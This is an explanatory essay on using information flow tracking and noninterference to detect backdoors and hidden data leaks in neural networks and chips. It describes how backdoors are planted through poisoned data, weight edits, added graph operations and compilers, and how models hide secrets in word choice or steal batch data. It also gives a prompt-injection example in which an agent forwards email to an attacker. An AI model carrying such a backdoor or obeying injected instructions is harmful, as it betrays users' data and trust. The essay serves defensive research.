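# Information flow tracking inside neural networks: can it detect backdoors and hidden data leaks in the weights?

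## Neural networks, backdoors and hidden leaks

Information flow tracking is a computer security technique for tracing data through a computation. An analyst attaches a label, also called a taint, to data where it enters (the source). Fixed rules pass the label from each operation's inputs to its result, and the analyst checks whether the label reaches an output where it should not be (the sink). A label may record that data is secret or that it came from somebody untrusted. Engineers use the technique on software and chip designs, and in chip designs it has exposed malicious circuits.

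A neural network is also a computation, made of very many simple arithmetic steps. Two common worries about these networks look like questions about information flow. One is that a model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The other is that the model leaks private data. Whether label-following helps with either depends a good deal on what a network is made of.

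### What a network computes

The basic unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a non-linear function f. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give this standard description. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the unit computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's output on a given run is called its activation. People usually count the biases among the weights, since training sets both.

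A layer consists of many units that read the same inputs. If each unit's weights form one row of a matrix W, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), and the result is the input of the next layer. Without ReLU, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication and addition, and each input would contribute to the output independently of the others. ReLU allows a network to respond only when two conditions hold together, which backdoors depend on.

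Language models add an operation called attention. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each. From each list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. It scores a token's query against the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one (a step called softmax), and adds up the values in those proportions. This moves information from one token to another. The shares are activations, not weights, because the model computes them anew for each text. How strongly one token influences another therefore depends on the text. The model finally outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

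Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random numbers, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes training as taking in an architecture and a dataset and producing weights that encode information derived from the data. Researchers still know little about how a model stores any specific piece of information.

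### The computation graph and the weights

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for moving models between software frameworks, stores a model's operations separately from its learned numbers. For example, a linear regression in this format has two nodes. MatMul multiplies the input x by a matrix a, and Add adds a constant c to the result. The nodes specify the operations and the named values they work on, while the learned numbers a and c are stored in a list of "initializers". The ONNX specification requires that a graph have no cycles, that its nodes be listed in an order in which a computer can run them, and that each value be defined only once. Anyone with the file can therefore trace which values feed into which without looking at the learned numbers.

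The computation graph lists the operations and how they connect, but leaves out the values of the weights. The same graph can recognise traffic signs with one set of weights and faces with another. It is short enough for a person or a simple program to go through. A large model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

Networks also make choices differently from ordinary programs. A program branches, running one piece of code or another, while a typical network performs the same operations on every input. The network's choices appear only in the values it computes, for instance when a ReLU outputs zero. ONNX does have an If operator that runs one of two sub-graphs, but its documentation recommends avoiding such structures where possible because they are usually slow and complex.

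### Backdoors and where attackers plant them

A backdoor has two parts, a trigger and an effect. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, by Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a network whose behaviour changes when the input contains a secret trigger. Otherwise, the network behaves as its user intends and scores well on tests.

The trigger may be a small patch in a photograph or a rare phrase in a text, but it can also be more diffuse. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, built more than 19,000 test models, roughly half of them with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that worked only in one part of the picture, in one colour or on one class of object, and others that tinted the whole image like a photo filter. For language models, *You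 Are the Trigger* (2026) cites cases where the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). The effects vary as much as the triggers, and an image classifier may, for example, misread a stop sign. One language model that Reese and colleagues discuss behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes into code when it gave the year as 2024.

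The definition is less clear in practice. The TrojAI teams had trouble telling a backdoored network from one that was bad at a particular class. They also found that ordinary training produces accidental shortcuts, such as relying on grass to identify cows, and that an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. A network's behaviour alone may therefore not show whether someone planted a backdoor.

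An attacker can plant a backdoor in several places, of which the training data is the best known. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples and pairs them with the wrong answer, and the model learns the association during ordinary training. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded by poisoning 1% of the data in one setting and as little as 0.005% in others.

An attacker who controls the training can be more direct. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) formalises this attack. The attacker starts from a clean model f_θ₀ and trains it on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. One term of the training objective preserves normal behaviour, another enforces the triggered behaviour, and a factor λ controls the strength of the backdoor. The resulting model, f_θ*, is the same function with different parameters.

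An attacker can even skip training and calculate the change to the weights directly. One method that Reese and colleagues describe treats a layer of a language model as a lookup table, in which one matrix computes a key and the next returns the value stored under it. The attacker solves for the weight change that makes the trigger's key return a value they choose. The method worked with fifteen clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rates were often near 100%.

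All these routes produce a weight backdoor, which is stored in the learned parameters and leaves the computation graph unchanged.

An architectural backdoor, by contrast, consists of operations that somebody added or rewired in the graph. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built one by running an extra connection from the raw image to a late layer of an image classifier. Fixed operations along this connection compute two quantities for each small patch, one that is large where the patch has white pixels and one that is large where it has black pixels, and multiply them. The product is large only on something like a black-and-white checkerboard, where it swamps the activations from the normal path. In one test, they discarded all the weights of their backdoored models and retrained from scratch on a dataset of faces. This removed the weight backdoors they used for comparison, but the architectural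 one survived and, with the checkerboard present, cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing.

Finally, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the compiler, the program that translates a model into code for particular hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) wrote a malicious compiler step that inserts a trigger detector during translation, so the training data, weights and original architecture are all clean. One of their text triggers is a secret pattern in the spacing of the word "and". An attacker can also exploit a compiler that hasn't been tampered with. Compilers reorder arithmetic for speed, which slightly changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed models that amplify these differences, with a trigger that did nothing before compilation and worked every time afterwards.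 Inspecting the source model would have missed both attacks, which is a reason to examine the compiled model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how worrying changes to the graph are. Reese and colleagues left them out of TrojAI because a buyer can compare the graph with a published design and ask about any deviation. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) are less confident. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, they report a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-graph. Both groups may be right. A mechanical comparison will find an extra node that a human reader overlooks, but it needs a trusted graph, and a new or automatically designed architecture may not have one.

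### Two kinds of hidden leak

A model can leak the data that users give it at run time when its output carries information about a part of the input that the output's reader should not learn. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to encode a secret from the prompt in the word choices of a natural-looking reply. Such a leak can operate during normal use, without a trigger. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed that such a leak can also pass data from one customer to another when a server processes their requests together.

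The other kind of leak concerns the training data, which may remain in the weights after training ends. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights store that piece in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it in its outputs.

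*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization in terms of probability. The probability that a model continues a prompt with a given passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Loosely, a model has memorized a training passage if it assigns the passage an unusually high probability, judged against comparable text it never trained on. Extraction also requires a prompt that reliably makes the model produce the passage. Some memorized passages can't be extracted this way, so a failed attempt does not show that the weights are free of the data.

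The baseline guards against mistaking text copied from the prompt for text stored in the weights. If a user types in the first line of a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the line appears in the output whether or not the novel was in the training data. If the model produces the line without being given it, the line came from the weights. The output is the same in both cases, so labels are needed to record where the text came from.

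Memorization is usually unintended, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) showed that a malicious training algorithm can write data directly into the parameters, for instance into their lower bits, which have almost no effect on accuracy. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) demonstrated that compromised third-party training code can hide training samples in a model's weights so that they survive compression of the model. In such attacks the data leaks through the weights themselves, and whoever obtains the file may be able to recover the data without running the model. An analyst would have to carry information-flow labels through training to track this kind of leak, whereas a run-time leak begins and ends while the model is in use.

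### What a defender can see

A defender with white-box access has the computation graph and all the weights, and can therefore compute every activation on any input. A defender with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

Black-box testing can miss a backdoor because the model looks normal to a tester who never hits on the trigger. Clifford and colleagues call their backdoor "blackbox-undetectable" because it leaves the outputs on clean inputs unchanged and its trigger is too hard to guess. That claim seems reasonable for their image trigger, which has 300 bits of entropy, meaning that it would take 300 correct yes-or-no guesses to find it. The claim is more debatable for the text trigger, which has 22 bits, or about four million possibilities. A patient defender who knew the style of trigger could perhaps try them all. White-box access removes the need to guess blindly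 but doesn't guarantee success. Childress and colleagues point to cryptographic constructions that may defeat even a defender who has all the weights.

### A small network and its clean twin

An example with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, is enough to contain both a backdoor and a leak. Let x be public, s secret and t the trigger. The network computes

y = x + ReLU(2s + 2t − 3).

It has a single ReLU unit with weights 2 and 2 and bias −3, and the final step adds that unit's activation to x. An observer knows x and sees y but is not supposed to learn s.

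A clean twin of a backdoored model has the same computation graph but lacks the hidden behaviour. Here the twin has −5 in place of −3, so it computes y = x + ReLU(2s + 2t − 5).

| s | t | 2s + 2t − 3 | y, backdoored network | 2s + 2t − 5 | y, clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | x | −5 | x |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | x | −3 | x |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | x | −3 | x |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x + 1 | −1 | x |

When t is 0, the first network outputs x regardless of the secret s. When t is 1, it outputs x + s, so the observer can subtract x to recover the secret. The twin always outputs x. The two networks differ only in the value of the bias, so this is a weight backdoor that leaks a run-time input.

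Defenders of real models rarely have access to the twin. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when the attacker had fine-tuned a known public model, because the defender could then examine the differences from the original. Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights differ widely even when nothing is wrong. Suppose an analyst has white-box access to one of the two small networks but does not know which one. The analyst labels s and follows the label through the multiplications, the additions and the ReLU to y. Would this reveal the difference between the two networks?

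## Noninterference, and which flow rules a backdoor breaks

It would not, because the label on s reaches y in both networks. The rules for passing it on do not depend on whether the bias is −3 or −5. Yet the two networks differ in what an observer can learn about s. A definition of information flow that does not mention labels helps show this difference.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the standard definition, which they named noninterference. They modelled a computer as a machine that several users share. Users issue commands, the commands change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if the second group would have seen exactly the same outputs had the first never issued its commands. In symbols, let w be any sequence of commands, and let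 P_G(w) be the same sequence with group G's commands deleted. G does not interfere with a user u if

out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w)) for every w.

For example, suppose a file did not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, writing and deleting it do not interfere with user u. Then u must always find that the file does not exist, whatever other users have done with it.

A network receives its input all at once, so a later form of the definition suits it better. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, divides a program's variables into public and secret ones. The program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same public values also end with the same public values. For a function f with a public input x and a protected input s, this means

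f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for all x, s and s′.

The equation covers only the function's output, so it omits anything an observer can learn from the running time. Smith gives a program that seems to do the same amount of work for every secret, but on one computer it took twice as long when the secret was zero because of how it used the processor's cache.

In the small networks, x and t both count as public, because the attacker picks the trigger and knows it. The clean twin satisfies noninterference because its output never changes with s, while the backdoored network violates it whenever t = 1. The definition therefore distinguishes the two networks, which the label could not do.

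A single run would not have shown whether y depends on s. Suppose the analyst records x = 0, s = 1, t = 1 and y = 1. The 1 in the output may have come from s, but a network that computes x + t and ignores s would also output 1. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs a second run with s changed to 0 and x and t unchanged.

Clarkson and Schneider generalized this point in *Hyperproperties* (2009). Some security policies can be checked one run at a time. For example, if a program must never write to the network after reading a file, the log of one run that does so proves a breach. Noninterference can't be checked this way, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider therefore treat such a policy as a set of permitted systems, where each system is the set of all its runs, and call it a hyperproperty.

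Lamport and Schneider (2021) explain in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* that self-composition replaces a question about several runs of a system with a question about one run of a derived system. For a network, the derived system would be two copies side by side that share the public input but receive different secrets, and the test is whether their outputs ever differ. One pair of differing outputs proves a violation, but proving that there is none means covering every possible pair, and even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible values.

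### Labels as an approximation

Nobody can try that many pairs, so practical tools use labels instead. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave labels a mathematical structure. Each value has a security class. A relation A → B holds if information in class A may flow to class B, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from A and B together. Denning showed that under fairly mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, in which A ⊕ B is the lowest class that both A and B may flow into. In a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, for instance, a class can be any subset of those three categories. A result that combines medical and financial data has the class {medical, financial}, and it may flow only to places whose class includes both.

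The same structure also applies to trust. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, distinguishes confidentiality, which limits where sensitive data may go, from integrity, which limits what untrustworthy data may influence. In an integrity lattice, "untrusted" sits above "trusted", so anything computed from a mix of the two counts as untrusted.

One of Denning's assumptions explains what went wrong with the small networks. The operator ⊕ does not depend on the function that combines the values. Whether a program adds a and b or does something far more complicated with them, the result has the class a ⊕ b. The output y therefore gets the combined class of x, s and t in both networks. The bias makes no difference, since constants take the lowest class. (Hardware trackers can use finer rules that also look at the values entering each gate.)

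Labels must also follow information that no instruction copies. In an explicit flow, the program computes the result from the labelled data:

```
a := secret
b := a + 1
leak := b
```

In an implicit flow, the labelled data decides which computation takes place. The following program is adapted from Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*:

```
leak := 1
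if secret = 0 then
    leak := 0
```

If the secret is either 0 or 1, `leak` always ends up equal to it. But when the secret is 1, the program skips the last line, and a tracker that follows only this run finds only a constant in `leak`. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe this as the main weakness of purely run-time tracking. A run-time tracker can compensate by treating everything after the branch as secret, but then labels only become more restrictive, and results soon become too restricted for their intended use. Static analysis handles this better because it examines both branches before the program runs. The issue matters for networks because a programmer can write a ReLU as a branch that returns the constant 0 for negative numbers. A careless tracker would then drop the label whenever the unit is off, even though the unit being off reveals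 something about the input.

A tracker is sound if it never misses a real flow. Denning and Denning proved this of their own method, which certifies a program only if the program is secure. The price is that it rejects some secure programs as well. They showed that no method can get every case right, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever halts. Their example of a harmless reject is

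```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

where the two conditions contradict each other, so z never reaches y. The clean twin is much the same. Its ReLU unit never switches on, yet the wiring from s to y is there. Goguen and Meseguer had this sort of thing in mind when they complained that flow analysis produces many cases that "actually cannot occur" but still need analysing.

### Random outputs and permitted releases

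A language model samples its words at random, so two runs on identical inputs may differ, and comparing single outputs proves little. Requiring only that the secret not change the set of possible outputs is too weak, as Smith shows with an example from John McLean. A coin flip decides the order in which two threads write to a public variable. One writes the secret, a number from 1 to 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. Any final value from 1 to 100 is possible whatever the secret is, but the final value equals the secret with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 101/200, while every other number has probability 1/200.

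For language models the weak version is almost empty. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without further restrictions any text can follow any prompt. The useful version compares probabilities:

p(y | x, s) = p(y | x, s′) for every text y and all x, s and s′.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) adopt a definition of this kind in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, where the protected input is the training data that a particular user has no right to see. They contrast it with differential privacy, which allows the data to have a small, bounded effect on the output. A defender with white-box access can compute the probabilities directly, but a black-box tester has to estimate them from samples and may well miss a slight shift.

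Noninterference is often too strict for practical systems. A password checker has to reject wrong guesses, and each rejection reveals a little about the password. A census bureau has to publish totals that depend on private answers. Such systems need declassification, which means deliberately removing a label so that data may be released. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens and when. A policy on what a system releases can be written as a weaker form of noninterference. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, then f(s) = f(s′) must hold whenever s and s′ are both odd or both even.

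An attacker can also exploit permitted releases. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a policy that lets a shop log four digits of a credit card number per purchase but does not specify which four. An attacker could ask for different digits each time and assemble the whole number. One of their principles for sound policies is that a permitted release must not mask other leaks.

### Dependence is not malice

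With these definitions in place, the main argument against using flow tracking as a backdoor detector is short:

1. Flow tracking reports whether an output depends on an input.
2. A clean classifier's output properly depends on its whole input.
3. A backdoor changes how the output depends on the input, but often not whether it does.
4. So finding a dependence does not identify a backdoor.

It might seem that the trouble lies only in the crudeness of labels, and that an exact test of noninterference would do better, as it did for the small networks. But those networks were a special case, since the clean one ignored s altogether. Consider a network that should count how many of two warning signs are in view, with a and b each equal to 1 if the sign is there. The clean version computes

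y = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 2)

and the backdoored version computes

y = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

The clean and backdoored networks agree unless both signs are present, in which case the clean network outputs 2 and the backdoored one outputs 0. In both networks, changing either a or b alone can change the output, so a perfect noninterference checker would correctly return the same verdict on each input for both.

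The first premise is open to challenge because policies for partial release can describe *how* an output may depend on an input. A rule for a traffic-sign classifier could require equal outputs for any two pictures that show the same sign. That would catch the backdoor, but somebody would first have to specify which sign every possible picture shows. Checking the rule would mean proving the classifier consistent with that specification, and any clean classifier that makes mistakes would probably fail. Sabelfeld and Myers similarly observe that a system can damage integrity by computing incorrectly, so enforcing integrity strongly requires a proof that the program is correct.

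The second premise seems safe for photographs, where the object may appear anywhere in the frame, and for text, where any word may alter the meaning. It is weaker for inputs with separate fields, some of which perhaps should not affect the result. The third premise also has exceptions, such as the first small network, whose backdoor created a dependence on s that the twin lacked. These gaps suggest the objection that flow tracking might still find backdoors if the defender chose a better rule than "the output must not depend on the input".

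### Would a better rule work?

A rule violation is evidence of a backdoor only if a backdoored model is more likely to break the rule than a clean one. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the first probability to the second. If every clean model breaks the rule, this ratio cannot exceed one, so a violation is not evidence of a backdoor. Four rules look promising enough to test this way.

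**A feature declared irrelevant must not affect a decision.** A bank might declare that an applicant's postcode must not affect a loan decision. If the postcode was among the inputs during training, even a clean model will almost certainly break this rule, because training adjusts any weight that reduces the error even slightly and seldom cancels an input as exactly as the hand-made twin does. Noninterference covers all possible applicants, so one borderline decision that changes with the postcode is a violation. The TrojAI teams' example of networks that rely on grass to identify cows shows the same problem in images. If the bank removed the postcode from the input, clean and backdoored models would both satisfy the rule. The rule does help if the designers built a graph with no path from the postcode to the decision, because such a path in the delivered model means that somebody has changed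 the graph.

**Confidential context must not affect a public output.** A clean model breaks the strict form of this rule. Suppose a company gives an assistant a confidential memo and asks it to draft a public reply. If the memo is meant to inform the reply, the reply should depend on it. Even if the company tells the model to ignore the memo, attention still mixes its tokens into the computation, which will probably shift the next-word probabilities slightly.

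The company could loosen the rule by declassifying the memo's conclusion, so that two memos must lead to the same distribution of replies only if they share a conclusion. Even a clean model would probably break this looser rule, because a memo's phrasing tends to affect the phrasing of the reply. Word choice is also where the TrojanStego models described earlier hide their secrets. Smith noted that it is hard to allow small leaks without also letting a malicious program leak a great deal.

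**Untrusted text must not affect a privileged action.** This rule applies to agents, which are language models that can call tools such as an email program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker, and an agent that complies breaks the rule.

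Legitimate tasks can also break the strict rule. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no fixed sequence of tool calls and final response solves it for all the data the agent might find. Their example is a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, which requires the agent to read the list and act on it. If the list comes from an untrusted source, even an agent with no backdoor violates the strict rule. Enforcing the rule can leave the agent unable to continue. *APPA* (2026) describes how an agent that has read untrusted data stays stuck because its label can only get worse, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that an agent's label quickly becomes too restrictive.

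Even a harmful violation does not show that the model has a backdoor, because planted instructions of this kind, known as prompt injection, also work on models that nobody has tampered with. Blocking the harmful action may still be worthwhile, since the block works whatever the cause.

**One user's data must not affect another user's output.** Servers often batch requests from several users, and no user has a legitimate reason to influence another's output. An ordinary model keeps the requests separate and so obeys the rule. Küchler and colleagues built architectural backdoors that break it. When the attacker's prompt begins with a string such as "@@get", added operations copy memory between positions in the batch, so the attacker receives the victim's output. Another version replaces the victim's output with the attacker's. A third steers the model's activations, for example to make it refuse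 the victim's request or repeat the victim's input.

This rule is by far the best of the four. It also suits label tracking, because if requests never mix in the graph, no choice of weights can make them mix. Küchler and colleagues could therefore prove isolation from the graph alone. A violation doesn't prove an attack, though, so an analyst who finds a path between users still has to work out what it does. They found more than 200 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that break the rule by accident. These models use dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers using a scale computed from the current data, in this case the whole batch. Some mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, also break the rule unintentionally when requests compete for the same sub-network.

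A model can obey the rule and still contain other backdoors. For example, a weight backdoor that makes a classifier misread a stop sign changes the output only for pictures that contain the trigger, so every other user's output is unchanged.

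## Taint tracking in hardware, gate by gate

Label tracking has had its clearest successes against hidden malicious behaviour in chip designs. Engineers also use it widely on software, where they call it taint tracking. A dynamic taint tracker follows labels while a program runs. Typical sources are network traffic, files and user input, and typical sinks are database commands and jump addresses. For example, when a website builds a database query from a name that a visitor typed, the label spreads from the name to the query. If the name contains a command to delete a table, the tracker can then stop the query. Dynamic trackers still miss implicit flows through instructions that the program skips.

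### Shadow bits and shadow rules

*Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues, 2009) moved the labels down to the gates, the tiny circuits that make up a chip. A gate computes one bit from one or two others. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. In gate-level tracking, every wire a gets a shadow bit, taint(a), which is 1 if the wire carries a label and 0 otherwise. Every gate gets a small companion circuit that computes the shadow bit of the gate's output.

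The companion circuit should output 1 exactly when a change in the labelled inputs could change the gate's output, with the unlabelled inputs held at their current values. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, there are four cases:

- If neither input has a label, nothing labelled can change, so taint(out) = 0.
- If only b has a label, the value of a decides. When a = 0 the output is 0 whatever b is, and when a = 1 the output equals b. So taint(out) = a.
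- If only a has a label, the same reasoning gives taint(out) = b.
- If both have labels, changing them can always change the output, so taint(out) = 1.

One formula covers all four cases, with · for "and" and + for "or":

taint(out) = a·taint(b) + b·taint(a) + taint(a)·taint(b).

The same method gives rules for the other gates. An OR gate with a 1 on one input outputs 1 regardless of the other input, so a 1 blocks the other input's label, as a 0 does at an AND gate. An XOR gate never blocks a label, because flipping either input always flips the output.

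| Gate | taint(out) |
|---|---|
| a AND b | a·taint(b) + b·taint(a) + taint(a)·taint(b) |
| a OR b | (NOT a)·taint(b) + (NOT b)·taint(a) + taint(a)·taint(b) |
| a XOR b | taint(a) + taint(b) |

The small backdoored network contains a unit, ReLU(2s + 2t − 3), that acts as an AND gate. When s and t are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the analyst labels only the secret s, then taint(s) = 1 and taint(t) = 0, and the AND rule reduces to taint(out) = t.

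| s | t | s AND t | Label if the rule merely merges labels | Label under the AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The merging rule labels the output every time. The AND rule labels it exactly when the trigger is on, which is when the network leaks. In the third row the output is 0, just as it is with the trigger off, but it carries a label because it would have been 1 if s had been 1. Establishing this kind of dependence normally takes a second run, but here one run is enough because whoever derived the rule had already compared every possible run of the gate. For one gate, the rule is therefore an exact test of noninterference at the current values of the unlabelled inputs.

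The gate rule avoids more unnecessary labels in larger circuits. *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking* (Hu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a 32-bit secret combined by AND with the constant 1. A merging rule labels all 32 bits of the result, while the gate rule labels only one, because the other 31 are always 0. The gate rule also removes the label from a counter when a trusted signal resets it to zero, whereas a merging rule would keep the label permanently.

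### Why gates expose implicit flows

An `if` in a program becomes a multiplexer in a circuit. A multiplexer takes two values and a select bit, and outputs the value the bit selects. Both values are always present on wires, so the circuit has no skipped instruction for a tracker to miss.

In hardware, a program that sets `leak` to 1 and then resets it to 0 if the secret is 0 becomes a multiplexer. The secret is the select bit, which chooses between the constants 1 and 0. When only the select bit is labeled, the exact rule for a multiplexer labels the output if the two data inputs differ. Since 1 and 0 differ, `leak` is labeled in every run, including the one in which a software tracker would find only a constant.

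This completeness causes trouble on an ordinary processor. Tiwari and colleagues describe what happens when a program makes a conditional jump on labelled data. The label reaches the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. It stays there because each address depends on the one before, and it soon spreads to all the other registers. These labels are correct, because the data does affect when every later instruction runs.

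They therefore designed a processor that has no conditional jumps. It computes both branches of a choice and keeps one result, repeats each loop a fixed number of times, and restricts how programs address memory. The shadow circuits made this processor 70% larger but barely slower. Programming it took more effort, but labels spread only where a programmer would expect. A typical neural network already resembles this processor, since it performs the same operations on every input. It also runs for a fixed number of steps, so Denning and Denning's impossibility result, which concerns programs that may never halt, does not apply to it. The difficulty for both circuits and networks is the amount of resources that tracking requires.

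### Paths that split and rejoin

Using an exact rule for each gate does not make tracking exact for the whole circuit. The simplest case is a XOR a, which is always 0. If a carries a label, the XOR rule labels the output, because it treats the two inputs as though they could change separately. That label is a false alarm, though the tracker is still sound.

Multiplexers have the same problem if engineers build their shadow circuits from the AND and OR rules. Suppose both data inputs are an unlabelled 1 and only the select bit has a label. The output is 1 whichever input is selected, but the labelled select bit and its labelled inverse reach an OR gate by separate paths, so the OR rule labels the result.

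The clean twin can trigger this error too. Its unit ReLU(2s + 2t − 5) never switches on, so a tool that simplifies circuits would replace it with the constant 0, and no label would get through. But if the chip carries out the arithmetic as written, it adds s and t in binary by computing a sum bit, s XOR t, and a carry bit, s AND t. The unit would switch on only if s + t reached 3, which is 11 in binary, so the circuit tests whether both bits are 1, which never happens. When t = 1, both bits still carry labels from s, and the AND rule labels the result of the test. The tracker then reports a leak from the clean twin in exactly the cases where the backdoored network has a real one. Whether gate-level tracking can tell the two networks apart therefore depends on how the circuit implements the arithmetic.

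A truth table for the whole circuit would remove these errors, but for Tiwari and colleagues' small processor it would have about 2^769 rows. In *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave rejoining paths for future work and say that, in their experience, most false alarms come from crude rules for individual components. Research on rejoining paths continues in a Princeton thesis, *Advancing Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (2026).

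### What precision costs

Even exact rules for individual components can make a design much larger and slower to simulate. Fan and colleagues measured CellIFT, a leading tool that applies such rules to components like adders and multiplexers, on a processor design with 136,000 such components. The design grew to 5.81 times its original size, and simulating it took 143.72 times as long. Across the six processor designs they tested, the average slowdown was 34.65-fold.

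Using simple merging rules everywhere raised the average slowdown to 67-fold, because checking the false alarms took up most of the time. Fan and colleagues instead start with merging rules and use tests to find which ones to refine. When a label reaches the sink, their tool replays the same test with exact component rules. If the label no longer arrives, the alarm was false, and a solver looks for the smallest set of components that need more precise rules to prevent it. After some rounds, most of the circuit still has simple rules. In one processor they examined closely, nearly all the components that needed more precise rules were multiplexers.

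The average slowdown fell to 1.79-fold, with at most two false alarms left on any design. The new tool keeps one label per word (a group of bits that belong together), which alone cut the slowdown from 34.65-fold to 6.16-fold. Selective sharpening accounted for the remaining reduction. The idea of refining rules in response to false alarms comes from *Compass* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which still needed an engineer to guide the refinements.

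A single shadow bit records that labelled data arrived, but not which source it came from. Distinguishing sources requires more label bits, and *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) notes that each additional bit doubles the number of states the design can be in. Its tool therefore tracks one source at a time and combines the results.

### Catching malicious circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. Like a backdoor in a neural network, it usually has a trigger and an effect. Chip makers buy many parts of their designs from other companies, which gives attackers plenty of opportunities to insert one.

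Hu and colleagues tested gate-level tracking on eleven designs from Trust-HUB, a public collection of benchmark Trojans. Seven were circuits for the AES cipher and four for RSA. The method assumes that the analyst has the design but doesn't know the Trojan's trigger or effect.

| Designs | Effect of the Trojan | Triggers | Proof time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 AES | Leaks the key through a covert channel that spreads it over time | none (always on), single input, input sequence, counter | 406–410 |
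| 3 AES | Leaks the key by radio | single input, input sequence, counter | 397–411 |
| 2 RSA | Leaks the key through the ciphertext output | single input, counter | 319 and 991 |
| 1 RSA | Replaces the key to disable encryption | single input | 336 |
| 1 RSA | Replaces the key to leak the message | counter | 841 |

One of the AES Trojans, AES-T1700, shows how the search works. It activates only after more than 10^38 encryptions, so no ordinary test will trigger it. It then copies the key into a register and sends it out bit by bit through an output called "Antena". Hu and colleagues labelled only the key and found that the label could reach two outputs, Antena and the ciphertext, where the key's influence is normal. They then wrote the rule that Antena must never carry the label and gave it to a solver to prove.

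The proof failed when the solver returned a counterexample, a set of values for which the label reaches Antena from one particular register. The analysts next tried to prove that this register never carries the label, but that proof failed when the trigger, an internal signal called Tj_Trig, was on. They then simulated the circuit with Tj_Trig on and saw when the output contained key bits. The output also changed at other times, but those changes carried no label and revealed nothing about the key.

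The solver could consider any contents of the chip's registers, including a counter that had already finished, so the analysis didn't require running 10^38 encryptions. Those contents can include states the chip never reaches, so the analysts followed up with a second tool. In four of the AES designs, the trigger didn't matter because the key leaked through XOR gates, which pass labels whatever their inputs are.

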